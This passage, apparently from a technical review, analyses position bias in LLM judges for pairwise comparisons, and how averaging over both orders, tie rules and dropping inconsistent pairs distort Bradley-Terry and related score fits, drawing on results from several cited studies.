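| C | A | 5% | 12% |

Each option comes first in one pair and second in another, but the effects of order don't cancel. A gains 23 percentage points from coming first against B and loses only 7 from coming second against C. B loses 23 points from coming second against A and gains only 3 from coming first against C. As a result, the fitted scores put A 0.66 above B, although the two are equally good, and reduce B's lead over C from 3 to 2.3.

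The slot matters less in a lopsided comparison than in a close one, so an advantage in the lopsided comparison can't make up for a disadvantage in the close one. If C were as good as A and B, the three effects would be equal and cancel. So equal totals for each option are enough when one judge makes all the comparisons and the options are equally good, but not in general.

### When the order depends on the options

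Imbalance can also come from the method that selects the comparisons. To save money, some evaluations choose each new pair based on the results so far. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tests several such rules for finding the best few of 30 items. The researchers first collected every pair in both orders, 870 queries for each full set of comparisons, and then let each rule pick from them, so the rule rather than chance decided which item came first. A rule can therefore draw an unbalanced sample from a balanced collection. The paper's model includes a position term, but a plain Bradley-Terry model fitted to the same sample would not correct for order effects.

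The order may also depend on some visible property of the options. Liu and colleagues simulated five judges comparing eight candidates, with the order depending on how verbose the answers were. The judges' choices depended partly on position, length and whether an answer came from their own model family. Even with 10,000 judgments, a fit that allowed each judge its own sensitivity but included no bias terms had a typical error of 0.116 in the estimated win probabilities. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true values 55% of the time with 1,000 judgments, the smallest sample, but only 36% of the time with 10,000, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values as the sample grew.

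Adding only a length term reduced the error to 0.053, more than any other single term did. The researchers attribute this to the link between order and verbosity, which lets the length term absorb part of the position effect. But the length-only fit identified the best candidate in 12 of 100 simulations, while the fit with all three bias terms did so in 96 and had an error of 0.024. The simulated judges had three biases, so these errors don't isolate the effect of unbalanced order. They do show that correcting for length can hide a position effect without removing it.

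### One-sided order with real judges

Researchers have tested the effect of one-sided order with real judging models on three benchmarks. Chatbot Arena contains answers from 20 chatbots, MT-Bench from 6 chatbots, and PandaLM from 5 smaller language models. Each record has a prompt, two answers and a human verdict.

Of 21 judges that had seen the answers in both orders, the researchers took the five whose verdicts changed most often on Chatbot Arena after a swap: Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, GLM4-9B, Mistral-Small 3.2 and Qwen3-30B (with its reasoning turned off). They used this panel on all three benchmarks, in three conditions:

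- **Balanced:** the data include both orders of every comparison.
- **One-sided:** each pair of systems has a fixed standard order, much like the fixed list above. The data include all judgments in that order and only 5% of the swapped ones.
- **One-sided with position-only judges:** the researchers add eight artificial judges that choose the first answer 90% of the time, whatever it says.

In the one-sided condition, about 95% of the judgments come from the standard order. If that order puts the better option first, the fitted gap in the running example would be about 1.37, close to the 1.5 of a completely one-sided design. The artificial judges have a b of about 2.2 and don't respond to quality. Their votes would split evenly between the two answers in a balanced design, but here nearly all of them support the system placed first in the standard order.

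The researchers combined the models' judgments with a small number of human votes (300 for Chatbot Arena, 80 for MT-Bench and 60 for PandaLM). They measured how well the resulting scores predicted other human votes by calculating how much their log loss exceeded that of a Bradley-Terry model fitted directly to those votes.

| Method | One-sided order | With eight position-only judges added |
|---|---|---|
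| One Bradley-Terry fit to all judgments, ignoring judge and order | loss rises markedly | loss rises further |
| Separate scores for each judge, ignoring order | – | loss rises |
| Separate scores and a position effect for each judge | loss stays stable | loss stays stable |

This pattern held on all three benchmarks. The method in the second row told the judges apart, but its scores still got worse when the position-only judges were added. On Chatbot Arena, the researchers also reduced the share of swapped judgments in steps from full balance to zero, and the fits that included a position effect remained stable.

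This is a demanding test because the researchers chose the most order-sensitive judges for the panel and added artificial ones with an extreme bias. The same imbalance would probably distort a typical panel's scores less. However, one-sided data also occur in practice, as in PandaLM's original records, which show the answers in a one-sided order.

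## Showing both orders and averaging

Balancing the order removes the part of the error proportional to b. The simplest way to do this is to ask about every pair twice, once in each order, and average the two results. The model's preference for one slot then favours neither option, but averaging also shrinks the gaps between the fitted scores. The stronger the order effect, the more they shrink.

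### The procedure

If a researcher has only the model's choices, an option scores 1 on a pair if the model chose it in both orders, 1/2 if in only one, and 0 if in neither. A pair where the model's choice changes with the order is therefore scored the same as a tie, with 1/2 for each option.

Many models also give a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The researcher can then record the probabilities of "A" and "B" instead of a single answer. Let pᵢⱼ be the probability of choosing *i* when *i* comes first, and pⱼᵢ the probability of choosing *j* when *j* comes first. The probability of choosing *i* from the second slot is 1 − pⱼᵢ, so the average, as given in *Who can we trust?*, is

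p′ᵢⱼ = ½ [ pᵢⱼ + (1 − pⱼᵢ) ]

In the running example, 0.82 and 0.38 average to 0.60, which becomes a fractional y in the log loss. Treating the two prompts as separate comparisons, or pooling their counts, gives the same scores because the loss is linear in y.

Comparing all pairs of n options in both orders takes n(n − 1) calls, twice as many as in one order. In *Who can we trust?*, each judge compared 16 summaries of each of 100 articles, or 240 calls per article and 24,000 for a single criterion such as coherence. Liusie, Fathullah and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* that when the number of calls is limited, repeating a pair in the reverse order may not be the best use of a call.

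### One call in a random order

Asking about each pair once, in an order chosen by a coin flip, takes half as many queries. The expected outcome is the same as when averaging both orders, so with enough data the fit gives the same compressed scores. The two methods differ in how noisy those scores are.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of choosing the better option when it comes first and second, and m their average. The variance of one verdict in a random order has two parts:

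m(1 − m) = ½ [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] + ¼ (p₁ − p₂)²

The first part is the model's random variation within each order, and the second comes from the coin flip. In the running example they are 0.192 and 0.048. Using one call in each order removes the second part, so the average of the two verdicts has a variance of 0.096, compared with 0.120 for two calls that each use a random order. Showing both orders reduces the variance by 20% for the same number of calls. When the options are equally good, the reduction is exactly D², or 64% for a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time.

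These figures assume that a model's answers vary independently between calls. For a model that nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, such as GPT-4o-mini in the tests by Zarei and colleagues, most of the variance comes from the order. If such a model's choice changes with the order, a single call in a random order gives one option the whole win at random, while one call in each order gives each option half a win every time.

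The second call could instead go to a new pair, which helps when some matchups have quirks that the scores don't capture. For example, a judge might choose an answer unusually rarely against one particular rival. Suppose these quirks shift the choice probability with a variance of τ². Repeating a pair in the other order doesn't average them out, so it is better than adding a new pair only if ¼(p₁ − p₂)² is larger than τ². In the running example, new pairs would be the better use of the budget if the quirks had a standard deviation of more than 22 percentage points.

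### Why averaging shrinks the gap

Write σ(x) for the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−x). The probability averaged over the two orders is

m(d) = ½ [ σ(d + b) + σ(d − b) ]

If the options are equally good, the average is (σ(b) + σ(−b))/2, which is 1/2 for any b, so the model's preference for a slot no longer favours either option.

For other gaps, the log-odds of m simplify to

ln [ m / (1 − m) ] = d + ln [ (e^d + cosh b) / (1 + e^d cosh b) ]

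where cosh b = (e^b + e^−b)/2. Without an order effect, cosh b is 1 and the second term is zero. With one, cosh b is greater than 1 and the second term is negative for any positive d. In the running example it is −0.105, so the fitted gap is 0.395 instead of 0.5.

The size of the compression is easiest to see for options that are almost equally good. The slope of the logistic function at x is σ(x)σ(−x), so near d = 0 both terms of m rise at the rate σ(b)σ(−b). Without an order effect the rate would be 1/4. Since σ(b) is (1 + D)/2 and σ(−b) is (1 − D)/2, the ratio of the two rates is

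4 σ(b) σ(−b) = 1 − D²

Liu and colleagues derive this factor for judge sensitivity. It arises because a strong order effect moves both prompts onto the flatter parts of the logistic curve, where a difference in quality hardly changes the probability. The slope falls to 79% of its true value when b = 1, and to 36% when the judge picks the first of two equal options 90% of the time.

In a fit with one judge, this loss shrinks the gaps between scores. When several judges have separate sensitivities, it mostly lowers the fitted sensitivity of those with strong order effects. Liu and colleagues calculate that a judge with a true sensitivity of 1 and b = 4 would get a fitted sensitivity of 0.08 if the true gaps were spread evenly between −1 and 1.

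### The Thurstone factor

The same argument works for the Thurstone model, with the normal curve in place of the logistic one. Suppose that the model chooses the first-shown option with probability Φ(gap + b), where b is now in *probit* units, the units of the Thurstone scale. The averaged probability is ½ [ Φ(d + b) + Φ(d − b) ]. Its slope at d = 0 is the height of the normal density at b, compared with the height at zero for a model without an order effect. The ratio is

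φ(b) / φ(0) = exp(−b²/2)

A position effect in log-odds has to be converted to probit units before using this formula. A model that picks the first of two equal options 73% of the time has b = 1 in log-odds but 0.62 in probit units, because Φ(0.62) is about 0.73. Its Thurstone factor is 0.83, so gaps shrink slightly less than in the logistic model, where the factor is 0.79. The running example's gap shrinks from 0.31 to 0.26 in probit units. For the judge that picks the first option 90% of the time, b is 1.28 and the factor is 0.44, compared with 0.36 in the logistic model.

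The compression can also be understood through the Thurstone model. If position shifts the difference in utility by a fixed amount b, averaging over orders has the same effect as adding a random term to that difference, +b half the time and −b the other half. A fit that ignores position treats this term as ordinary variation in the language model's preferences. If each option has its own variance v, the compression factor is exp(−b²/[2(vᵢ + vⱼ)]), so pairs with more variable utilities are compressed less.

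### Compression is uneven

The factor 1 − D² applies only near d = 0, and larger gaps shrink by a smaller proportion. The table gives the log-odds of the averaged probability for two strengths of order effect.

| True gap | Averaged, b = 1 | Share kept | Averaged, b = 2.2 (D = 0.8) | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 79% | 0.18 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.80 | 80% | 0.39 | 39% |
| 2 | 1.67 | 84% | 0.93 | 47% |
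| 3 | 2.61 | 87% | 1.68 | 56% |
| 5 | 4.57 | 91% | 3.51 | 70% |

As the gap grows, the loss approaches ln(cosh b), which is 0.43 for b = 1, so the loss becomes a smaller share of the gap.

Because of this unevenness, no set of Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the averaged data exactly. Suppose three options have true scores of 0, 1.5 and 3, and b = 1. The averaged log-odds are 1.23 for each neighbouring pair and 2.61 for the outer pair. In a Bradley-Terry model, the outer gap must equal the sum of the two neighbouring gaps, which is only 2.45. Fitting all three pairs together gives neighbouring gaps of 1.26 and an outer gap of 2.52, so neither matches the data. *DIAL* proves that this mismatch occurs for almost any set of scores whenever b is not zero and the data include three options that are all compared with one another.

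The conflict can be too small to notice. In this example, the fit predicts that the best option beats the worst in 92.6% of comparisons, and the averaged data give 93.1%. With b = 2.2 the mismatch is larger, with inner log-odds that add up to 1.27 and a direct value of 1.68. For small b, *DIAL* gives the approximation

averaged log-odds ≈ d − (b²/2) · tanh(d/2)

The loss is thus proportional to b², and halving a small position effect cuts it to about a quarter.

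### Why the ranking can still be right

Compression does not change the expected ranking if every pair appears equally often in both orders and b is the same for all pairs. Option *i* then expects to win a total of

Wᵢ = Σⱼ m(sᵢ − sⱼ)

where the sum runs over its opponents. For any b, m increases with the gap. So if A is better than B, A has a higher expected win rate than B against every third option, and it wins more than half of its comparisons with B. A's total is therefore higher.

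The Bradley-Terry fit sets the scores so that each option's predicted total wins equal its actual total. By the same reasoning as before, an option with a higher fitted score has a higher predicted total, so the fitted ranking is the ranking by total wins, which in expectation is the true ranking.

The argument also holds for several judges with different position effects and sensitivities, provided that each judge compares all the pairs and all the judges share the same underlying scores. Each judge's win probability increases with the score gap, so the average over judges does too.

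If the judges disagree, averaging gives more weight to those with weaker order effects. Suppose one judge with b = 0 considers A better by 0.5, and another with b = 2.2 considers B better by 0.5. Their votes would cancel without order effects, but here A wins 54% of the comparisons, even though each judge saw both orders equally often.

The ranking can also go wrong if some pairs are missing. Suppose b = 1, and A is 3 better than D and is compared with it directly. B is 3.1 better than D, but the two are linked only through C, which is 1.55 worse than B and 1.55 better than D. Averaging shrinks the gap between A and D to 2.61. It shrinks the gaps between B and C and between C and D to 1.27 each, which puts B only 2.54 above D. The fit therefore ranks A above B, even though B is better and every comparison in the data appears in both orders.

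A position effect that varies between pairs, as GPT-4o-mini's did in tests by Zarei and colleagues, can cause the same problem in a complete design. Suppose A is 0.2 better than B and 1 better than C, so B is 0.8 better than C. If b is 2.2 in both of A's comparisons but zero between B and C, A's expected total is 1.11 wins and B's is 1.17. The strong order effect moves A's results closer to an even split, so B scores higher even though A is better.

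Even when the expected ranking is right, an order effect increases the number of calls needed to establish it. For two nearly equal options, the averaged difference in win rates and the variance within each order are both 1 − D² times what they would be for an unbiased judge. Detecting the difference with the same confidence therefore takes 1/(1 − D²) times as many calls. This multiplier is 1.3 for b = 1 and 2.8 for the judge that picks the first option 90% of the time. If the order is instead chosen independently at random for each call, the total variance does not fall, so the multiplier is squared, to 1.6 and 7.7.

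### Tests of the factor on real judges

Liu and colleagues tested the formula on 35,839 verdicts from 18 judges. The judges had compared answers from 45 models to 990 questions. Liu and colleagues estimated each judge's position effect and the models' scores on 594 of the questions. On 198 other questions, they kept these scores fixed and estimated each judge's sensitivity twice, once ignoring position and once including the position effect estimated from the 594 questions. The ratio of the two sensitivities should be close to 1 − D².

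Fifteen judges had a usable ratio. The correlation between the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios was 0.99, and the observed ratios were on average 1.03 times the predicted ones, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.08. The table shows six of the judges.

| Judge | D | Sensitivity, position ignored | Sensitivity, position included | Ratio | 1 − D² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3n-E4B | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
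| Llama-4-Scout | −0.71 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| cogito-v2-preview | −0.41 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.18 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| deepseek-chat | −0.06 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.01 | 1.00 |

The high correlation comes largely from the first two judges. Most of the others have a small D, so their predicted and measured ratios are both close to 1. Gemma and Llama-4-Scout both kept somewhat more sensitivity than predicted. This would be expected if many of the answers differed clearly in quality, because larger gaps shrink less.

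The three judges without a usable ratio all had D above 0.9, and for each of them one of the two sensitivity estimates was zero. The test therefore gives little evidence about the judges for which the formula predicts the greatest loss. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, picked the first answer in more than 99% of its verdicts on pairs it judged in both orders, so averaging those verdicts yields almost no information about quality.

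A constant b mathematically implies compression, so some agreement was to be expected. The new finding is that a position effect measured on one set of questions predicted the loss on another. Liu and colleagues also estimated scores and sensitivities together on this dataset and three others, and the median difference between observed and predicted ratios was between 0.4% and 6%.

They then tested averaging on the 64% of verdicts from pairs a judge had seen in both orders, averaging the two orders and refitting the sensitivities. To make the fits comparable, they multiplied each sensitivity by the typical size of the fitted scores. Across the same 15 judges, the median result was 0.93 times the value from a fit with a position term. The ratio was 0.71 for gemma-3n-E4B and 0.54 for Llama-4-Scout.

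So averaging made most of these judges look only slightly less sensitive than they were, but it made Llama-4-Scout look about half as sensitive as it was. The ratios also reflect a difference in data, because the fit with a position term used all the verdicts. This may be why four of the 15 ratios were not below 1.

A researcher who takes low sensitivity as a sign of poor judgment could drop or down-weight a judge that distinguishes good answers from bad ones. For eight of the judges, the dataset's creators had published sensitivities from a model without a position term. Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.98 between these sensitivities and how unevenly each judge chose between the two slots. Compression explains only part of this, because a biased judge can also be a poor one. Qwen2.5-7B had a moderate D of 0.36, but its sensitivity was 0.24, the lowest of the 15 judges, even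 when the fitted model included position.

### Averaging verdicts or probabilities

Averaging verdicts gives the same expected result as averaging probabilities if the model draws each verdict at random from those probabilities. But many researchers set the temperature to 0, which makes the model nearly always give its more probable answer. Its verdict then flips with the order on every pair whose gap is smaller than the position effect, so the pair in the running example contributes a gap of zero instead of 0.395. Results against other opponents may still separate the two options in such a pair, but comparing them directly no longer does. Every pair with a larger gap gives two wins to the same option.

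Wang and colleagues measured how much information is lost by turning each order's probability distribution into a verdict before averaging. They compared this method with averaging the two distributions and then choosing a winner. A correct winner earned one point and a tie half a point. The table gives accuracy when the judge had to choose between the two answers.

| Judge | Explanation first? | RewardBench: verdicts → probabilities | MT-Bench: verdicts → probabilities |
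|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 88.4% → 88.6% | 86.3% → 87.3% |
| GPT-4o | no | 89.7% → 90.5% | 85.6% → 85.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 68.9% → 74.2% | 76.2% → 80.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 58.9% → 68.6% | 63.0% → 76.5% |

Averaging probabilities was better in every row, by at most one point for GPT-4o and by 4 to 14 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The method can only matter when the two verdicts disagree, so a judge with many order-inconsistent pairs has more to gain. On those pairs, the model is often more confident in one order than the other, and its more confident choice tends to be right.

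The gain was even larger when the prompt also allowed a tie. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote an explanation before its judgment, its accuracy on RewardBench rose from 56.7% to 73.1% if the researchers averaged the probabilities from both orders before choosing the most probable answer. But the mean squared error also rose, from 0.240 to 0.265, because this method produces a winner even when the averaged probabilities are almost equal. Keeping the preference as a number instead of choosing a winner gave 73.2% accuracy and an error of 0.222, and a Bradley-Terry fit can use that number directly.

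### Averaging log-odds

Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities avoids the compression. Under the logistic model, the log-odds in favour of an option are d + b when it comes first and d − b when it comes second, so their average is exactly d. In the running example, the log-odds are 1.5 and −0.5, and their average is 0.5. *DIAL* describes the same operation as taking the geometric mean of the two odds. Half the difference between the two log-odds gives b. The method works even if b varies from pair to pair, as long as it is the same in both orders of each pair.

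Averaging the probabilities from the two orders and averaging their log-odds always give the same winner for a pair. If the average probability is above 1/2, the average log-odds are above zero, whether or not the logistic model holds. The choice of scale therefore affects only the size of the gap between the two options, but differences in gap size can change the ranking once the fit combines many pairs.

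Log-odds have the weakness of growing without limit in size as a probability approaches 0 or 1. Suppose an option's probability is 0.999 in one order and 0.5 in the other. The average log-odds are 3.5. If the first probability were 0.9999, they would be 4.6, while the average probability would barely change. A fit to log-odds would then depend heavily on tiny differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. Single verdicts can't be averaged this way, because each gives a probability of 0 or 1, which has infinite log-odds. Repeating each prompt ten times helps only if the model's answers vary.

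Liusie and colleagues had a related problem when they adapted the Bradley-Terry model to probabilities. In their model, the average score gap for a given probability went to infinity as the probability approached 0 or 1, so they based their bias correction on the most likely gap instead.

A judge that reasons before its verdict often puts nearly all the probability on one answer, as GPT-4o did in tests by Wang and colleagues. Averaging probabilities then gives nearly the same result as averaging verdicts, and log-odds are at their least reliable. Averaging log-odds therefore suits judges that answer without reasoning and give moderate probabilities best.

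### Turning averaged probabilities into wins

A researcher can also average the two probabilities and then count the option above 1/2 as the winner. Under the logistic model, the order effect then never changes which option wins, since m is above 1/2 whenever d is positive. But this discards the size of each preference. If the wins are fully consistent, the best option beats all the others and the second-best beats all but one, whatever the true gaps are. The fitted scores then reflect only the ranking, and the penalty on large scores determines how far apart they are.

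*Who can we trust?* compares fits to such wins with fits to the averaged probabilities, using eight open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters as judges. It evaluates the fits by their rank correlation with human ratings of the SummEval summaries, averaged over four criteria. Fits to wins had the higher correlation for six of the eight judges, with the largest difference for DeepSeek-LLM-7B (0.361 against 0.332). When the researchers combined all eight judges, fits to probabilities had the higher correlation (0.494 against 0.473).

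They attribute the advantage of wins to inconsistent probabilities. Judges that more often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A generally gained more from discarding the sizes of the probabilities, though Mistral-7B was an exception on coherence. Combining judges averages out some of these inconsistencies, so the sizes become useful again. But a rank correlation can't show which method measures the gaps between items more accurately, and fits to wins are poorly suited to measuring them.

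The same experiment gives indirect evidence that using both orders improves rankings. Its baseline ranked the summaries by their average win probability without fitting a model, and did worse than the Bradley-Terry fit to order-averaged probabilities for seven of the eight judges. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.361 for the baseline and 0.453 for the fit. The improvement probably came from averaging over orders, which the researchers describe only as a step before the Bradley-Terry fits. They credit the Bradley-Terry model instead, but when the data include every pair, the fit ranks options by their total averaged probability, so the baseline would have produced the same ranking from the same probabilities.

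## Counting order-inconsistent pairs as ties, or dropping them

Many researchers who show both orders combine the two verdicts into a single win, loss or tie instead of averaging them. They either count order-inconsistent pairs as ties or drop them. In the simplest case, counting them as ties gives the same scores as averaging. Dropping them widens the gaps between scores by an amount that depends on whether the model's two answers vary independently.

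### Rules for folding two verdicts

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, have language models judge one another's answers against a written set of values, such as kindness. A judge sees each pair of answers in both orders and can choose the first, choose the second or declare a tie. The researchers then check each of the two verdicts against the other:

- If the judge chose the same slot in both orders, both verdicts become ties.
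- Every other verdict stays as it was.

A win in one order and a tie in the other therefore remain one win and one tie. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a baseline that records a tie whenever the two verdicts differ. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used a judge to compare research proposals written by four models, and set aside every pair that didn't have the same winner in both orders.

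| Verdicts in the two orders | *EigenBench* | *TrustJudge* baseline | *What Proves You Wrong* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same option twice | two wins | win | win |
| Same slot twice | two ties | tie | set aside |
| An option once, a tie once | one win, one tie | tie | set aside |
| Tie twice | two ties | tie | set aside |

A win in one order and a tie in the other is evidence about quality, even though the order affected the verdict. Suppose a judge has b = 1, never varies, and declares a tie whenever its log-odds are between −0.8 and 0.8. In the running example, the better option has log-odds of 1.5 and −0.5 in the two orders, so it wins once and ties once. An option can get that result from this judge only if it is better by more than 0.2. Counting the pair as a tie or dropping it discards this information.

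### When half credit equals averaging

If the model must choose and answers once in each order, averaging already gives each option half a win on an inconsistent pair, just as a half-credit tie does. The only difference is that folding enters one result per pair instead of two verdicts. This halves the whole log loss, so the same scores minimise it. (A penalty on large scores would count for twice as much, unless the analyst halves it too.)

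Calling these pairs ties therefore does nothing about compression. The fitted gap in the running example is 0.395, as it was with averaging.

Folding changes the apparent sample size. Wang, Yuan and colleagues count each pair once, because treating the two orders as independent observations would double it. In the running example, a pair's credit of 1, ½ or 0 has a variance between 0.096 and 0.131, depending on how the two verdicts are related. A fit that counts two verdicts assumes a variance of 0.120. A fit that counts one pair assumes 0.240, which makes the error bars wider than necessary. Resampling whole pairs, as these researchers did, avoids both assumptions.

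Half credit and averaging can give different scores in three situations:

If the judge may declare ties, it can pick a winner in one order and declare a tie in the other. Averaging the two results gives the winner three quarters of the credit. The *EigenBench* rule keeps this value, but the *TrustJudge* baseline lowers it to one half.

Some studies repeat each prompt, take the majority verdict in each order, and count the pair as a tie if the two majorities disagree. With 25 independent repeats per order, the running example's gap shrinks to about 0.2, because the majority usually favours the first slot in both orders. A true gap of 1.5 grows to about 2.9, while averaging gives 1.23. With enough repeats, majority votes erase gaps smaller than the position effect and exaggerate larger ones.

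Some models of the choices include a tie parameter and treat a tie as a third outcome instead of half a win for each option. Davidson's model and Rao and Kupper's model both describe order-inconsistent pairs exactly, but under opposite assumptions about the random variation.

### Independent answers: Davidson's model

Davidson extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties in 1970. In the form given by Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, the probabilities of a win, a tie and a loss for option *i* are in the proportions

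e^(d/2) : ν : e^(−d/2)

where d is the score gap and ν sets how common ties are. With ν = 1, two equally good options tie a third of the time. The ratio of wins to losses is e^d for any ν.

Now suppose the model must choose, and its answers in the two orders vary independently. The odds of choosing *i* are e^(d+b) when it comes first and e^(d−b) when it comes second. Multiplying out the possibilities gives these proportions:

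- *i* in both orders: e^(d+b) · e^(d−b) = e^(2d)
- each option once: e^(d+b) + e^(d−b) = 2e^d cosh b
- *j* in both orders: 1

Dividing all three by e^d gives

e^d : 2 cosh b : e^(−d)

This is Davidson's model with a gap of 2d and a tie parameter of 2 cosh b. Fitting it to the folded results doubles every score, so the analyst has to halve them.

Among consistent pairs, the log-odds that *i* wins are 2d, whatever b is. Among inconsistent pairs, the log-odds for the direction of the flip are 2b, as shown earlier.

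Dropping the inconsistent pairs therefore leaves data that fit a Bradley-Terry model perfectly, but with the gaps between scores doubled. Halving the fitted scores recovers the true ones without compression. This works even if b differs from pair to pair, because b cancels out of the ratio. However, the method requires the two answers to be independent.

### Shared variation: the Rao-Kupper model

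The opposite assumption is that both calls share the same random variation. This could happen if the gap between two systems' answers varies from question to question, but the judge always gives the same verdict on the same prompt. Both orders contain the same two answers, so the gap is the same in both calls.

Let ε be this shared variation, drawn from a logistic distribution. The model chooses *i* from the first slot if d + b + ε is positive, and from the second slot if d − b + ε is positive. With a positive b, the second condition is harder to meet, so *i* wins in both orders whenever it holds. The same reasoning applies to *j*, and to a negative b with the slots reversed. With σ again standing for the logistic function,

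P(*i* in both orders) = σ(d − |b|)

P(*j* in both orders) = σ(−d − |b|)

and the remaining pairs are order-inconsistent. These are the formulas of the Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, in which a comparison is a tie unless one side's advantage exceeds a threshold. Here the threshold is |b|. The scores are unchanged, so fitting this model returns d itself.

Dropping the inconsistent pairs still exaggerates the gaps, though less than before. Small gaps grow by a factor of 1 + |D|, which is 1.46 when b = 1, and large gaps grow by about |b|.

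### The running example under each rule

The table shows the fitted gap for two options with a true gap of 0.5 and b = 1.

| Treatment of inconsistent pairs | Independent answers | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs affected | 58% | 44% |
| A full win for each option | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Half a win for each option | 0.395 | 0.395 |
| Dropped | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Davidson's model | 1.0 | 0.73 |
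| Rao-Kupper model | 0.62 | 0.5 |

Half credit gives the same result in both columns because it depends only on the choice probability in each order. The other treatments also depend on how the two answers are related. Dropping inconsistent pairs can therefore give an estimate from 1.5 to 2 times the true gap, even when the model's scores and position effect stay the same.

With two options, Davidson's model gives the same gap as dropping the pairs, because ν accounts for all the ties. With more options, the ties affect the scores. The logarithm of a tie's probability contains half of each option's score, so the fit matches each option's wins plus half its ties, as a half-credit fit does. If one judge compares every pair equally often, Davidson's model and the half-credit fit rank the options identically and differ only in the size of the gaps.

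Chang and colleagues fit a more elaborate version of Davidson's model, in which each judge has its own tie parameter and can weigh several aspects of the values differently. They then convert the fitted strengths into trust scores, which count half of each tie probability as a win. For one judge comparing two models, this conversion exactly undoes the stretching, so the ratio of the trust scores equals the ratio of wins plus half the ties. Turning two opposite verdicts into two ties then doesn't change the final gap. With more models, the conversion uses each model's chance of being the best of the whole group, and it no longer undoes the stretching exactly.

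The rule affects a large share of the data. In a test of five judges that could not declare a tie, about 20% of pairs were inconsistent when the judges first wrote a separate analysis of each answer. The share ranged from 15% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini to 28% for Claude 3 Haiku. Without the analyses, it averaged 32%.

### Which assumption is closer to real judges

One way to check is to repeat the same call. If the answers in the running example were independent, two identical calls would disagree 30% of the time with the better option first and 47% with it second. When Zarei and colleagues repeated their forced-choice runs, judges changed only 1.6% to 14.9% of their verdicts. Most of the variation in these judges' choices must therefore come from differences between the articles and summaries, which are the same in both orders.

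The tie parameter gives another check, because cosh b is at least 1 and so independent answers imply a ν of at least 2. For a single pair of systems, Davidson's estimate of ν is the number of ties divided by the square root of wins times losses. The published results of Wang, Yuan and colleagues give values from 0.54 to 1.23 for their six pairs of models. In an *EigenBench* experiment that compared 20 personas of Claude 3.5 Haiku, all the fitted tie parameters were between 1.15 and 1.62.

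The Rao-Kupper model fits the six pairs better. Solving its two equations for each pair gives thresholds between 0.63 and 1.05, and gaps that nearly add up. The gaps between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.62) and between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5 (1.62) sum to 2.24, and the direct estimate for GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 is 2.26. The threshold is not a clean estimate of |b|, because the counts combine flips with ties the judge declared.

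Shared variation alone cannot explain the flips either. If b were constant, every flip would favor the same slot, but most of the judges that Zarei and colleagues tested had some flips toward each slot. Those judges must have some independent variation, a position effect that differs between pairs, or both. Halving the scores after dropping pairs would therefore usually shrink the gaps between them too much.

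### Lost pairs and infinite scores

In a study by Wang, Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each proposed an experiment for each of 200 sets of four machine-learning papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared every pair of proposals for the same set in both orders. Of the 1,200 pairs, 250 had no consistent winner, so dropping inconsistent pairs would remove about 21% of the data.

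Dropping order-inconsistent pairs removes the most data where the options are closest. It removed 72 of the 200 comparisons (36%) between the two strongest models, but only 16 of 200 (8%) between the strongest and the weakest.

The next table compares fits to the published counts with and without these pairs.

| Model | Half credit for the 250 pairs | The 250 pairs dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.26 | 1.89 |
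| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| GLM-5 | −0.73 | −1.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.28 | −1.79 |

Dropping the pairs leaves the ranking unchanged but widens the range from 2.54 to about 3.7. The paper describes its published scores as a fit to the consistent pairs only, but those scores match the half-credit column.

The researchers also tried giving all 250 pairs to the lower-ranked model. This extreme assumption reversed the order of the top two models and of the bottom two, but the top two stayed above the others. With half credit, the ranking was the same in all 10,000 resamples of the data.

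Under either rule, an inconsistent pair doesn't help determine which of two options is better, because half credit adds the same amount to both sides and dropping the pair adds nothing. But the choice of rule does affect how much better one option appears. Suppose an option wins 10 of 100 pairs consistently and the other 90 are inconsistent. Half credit gives it 55 wins to 45 and a modest score gap of 0.20. Dropping the 90 pairs leaves it with 10 wins to 0 and an infinite fitted score.

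Statisticians call this *separation*. It occurs whenever the options split into two groups and no option in one group ever beats an option in the other. The likelihood then keeps rising as the groups' scores move apart. If an inconsistent pair counts as half a win for each option, a single such pair between the groups prevents this.

Separation is likely in small samples. Suppose a researcher compares the two options in the running example on ten questions, each in both orders. Dropping the inconsistent pairs leaves no finite estimate about 32% of the time if the answers are independent, and 14% if they share their variation. With half credit, this happens in fewer than one in 10,000 experiments in either case.

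Wang, Yuan and colleagues decided in advance how to handle separation, where one model wins essentially every consistent comparison with another. In that case they would report ranks, head-to-head results and how often resampling reproduced the ranking, but would not interpret the sizes of the scores. They did not need this rule for the full ranking, since even the weakest model won four consistent comparisons against the strongest. Glickman recommends a prior distribution for the scores, which keeps them finite when an option wins every comparison. The sizes of the largest gaps between scores then depend partly on the prior.

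### Comparisons of tie policies

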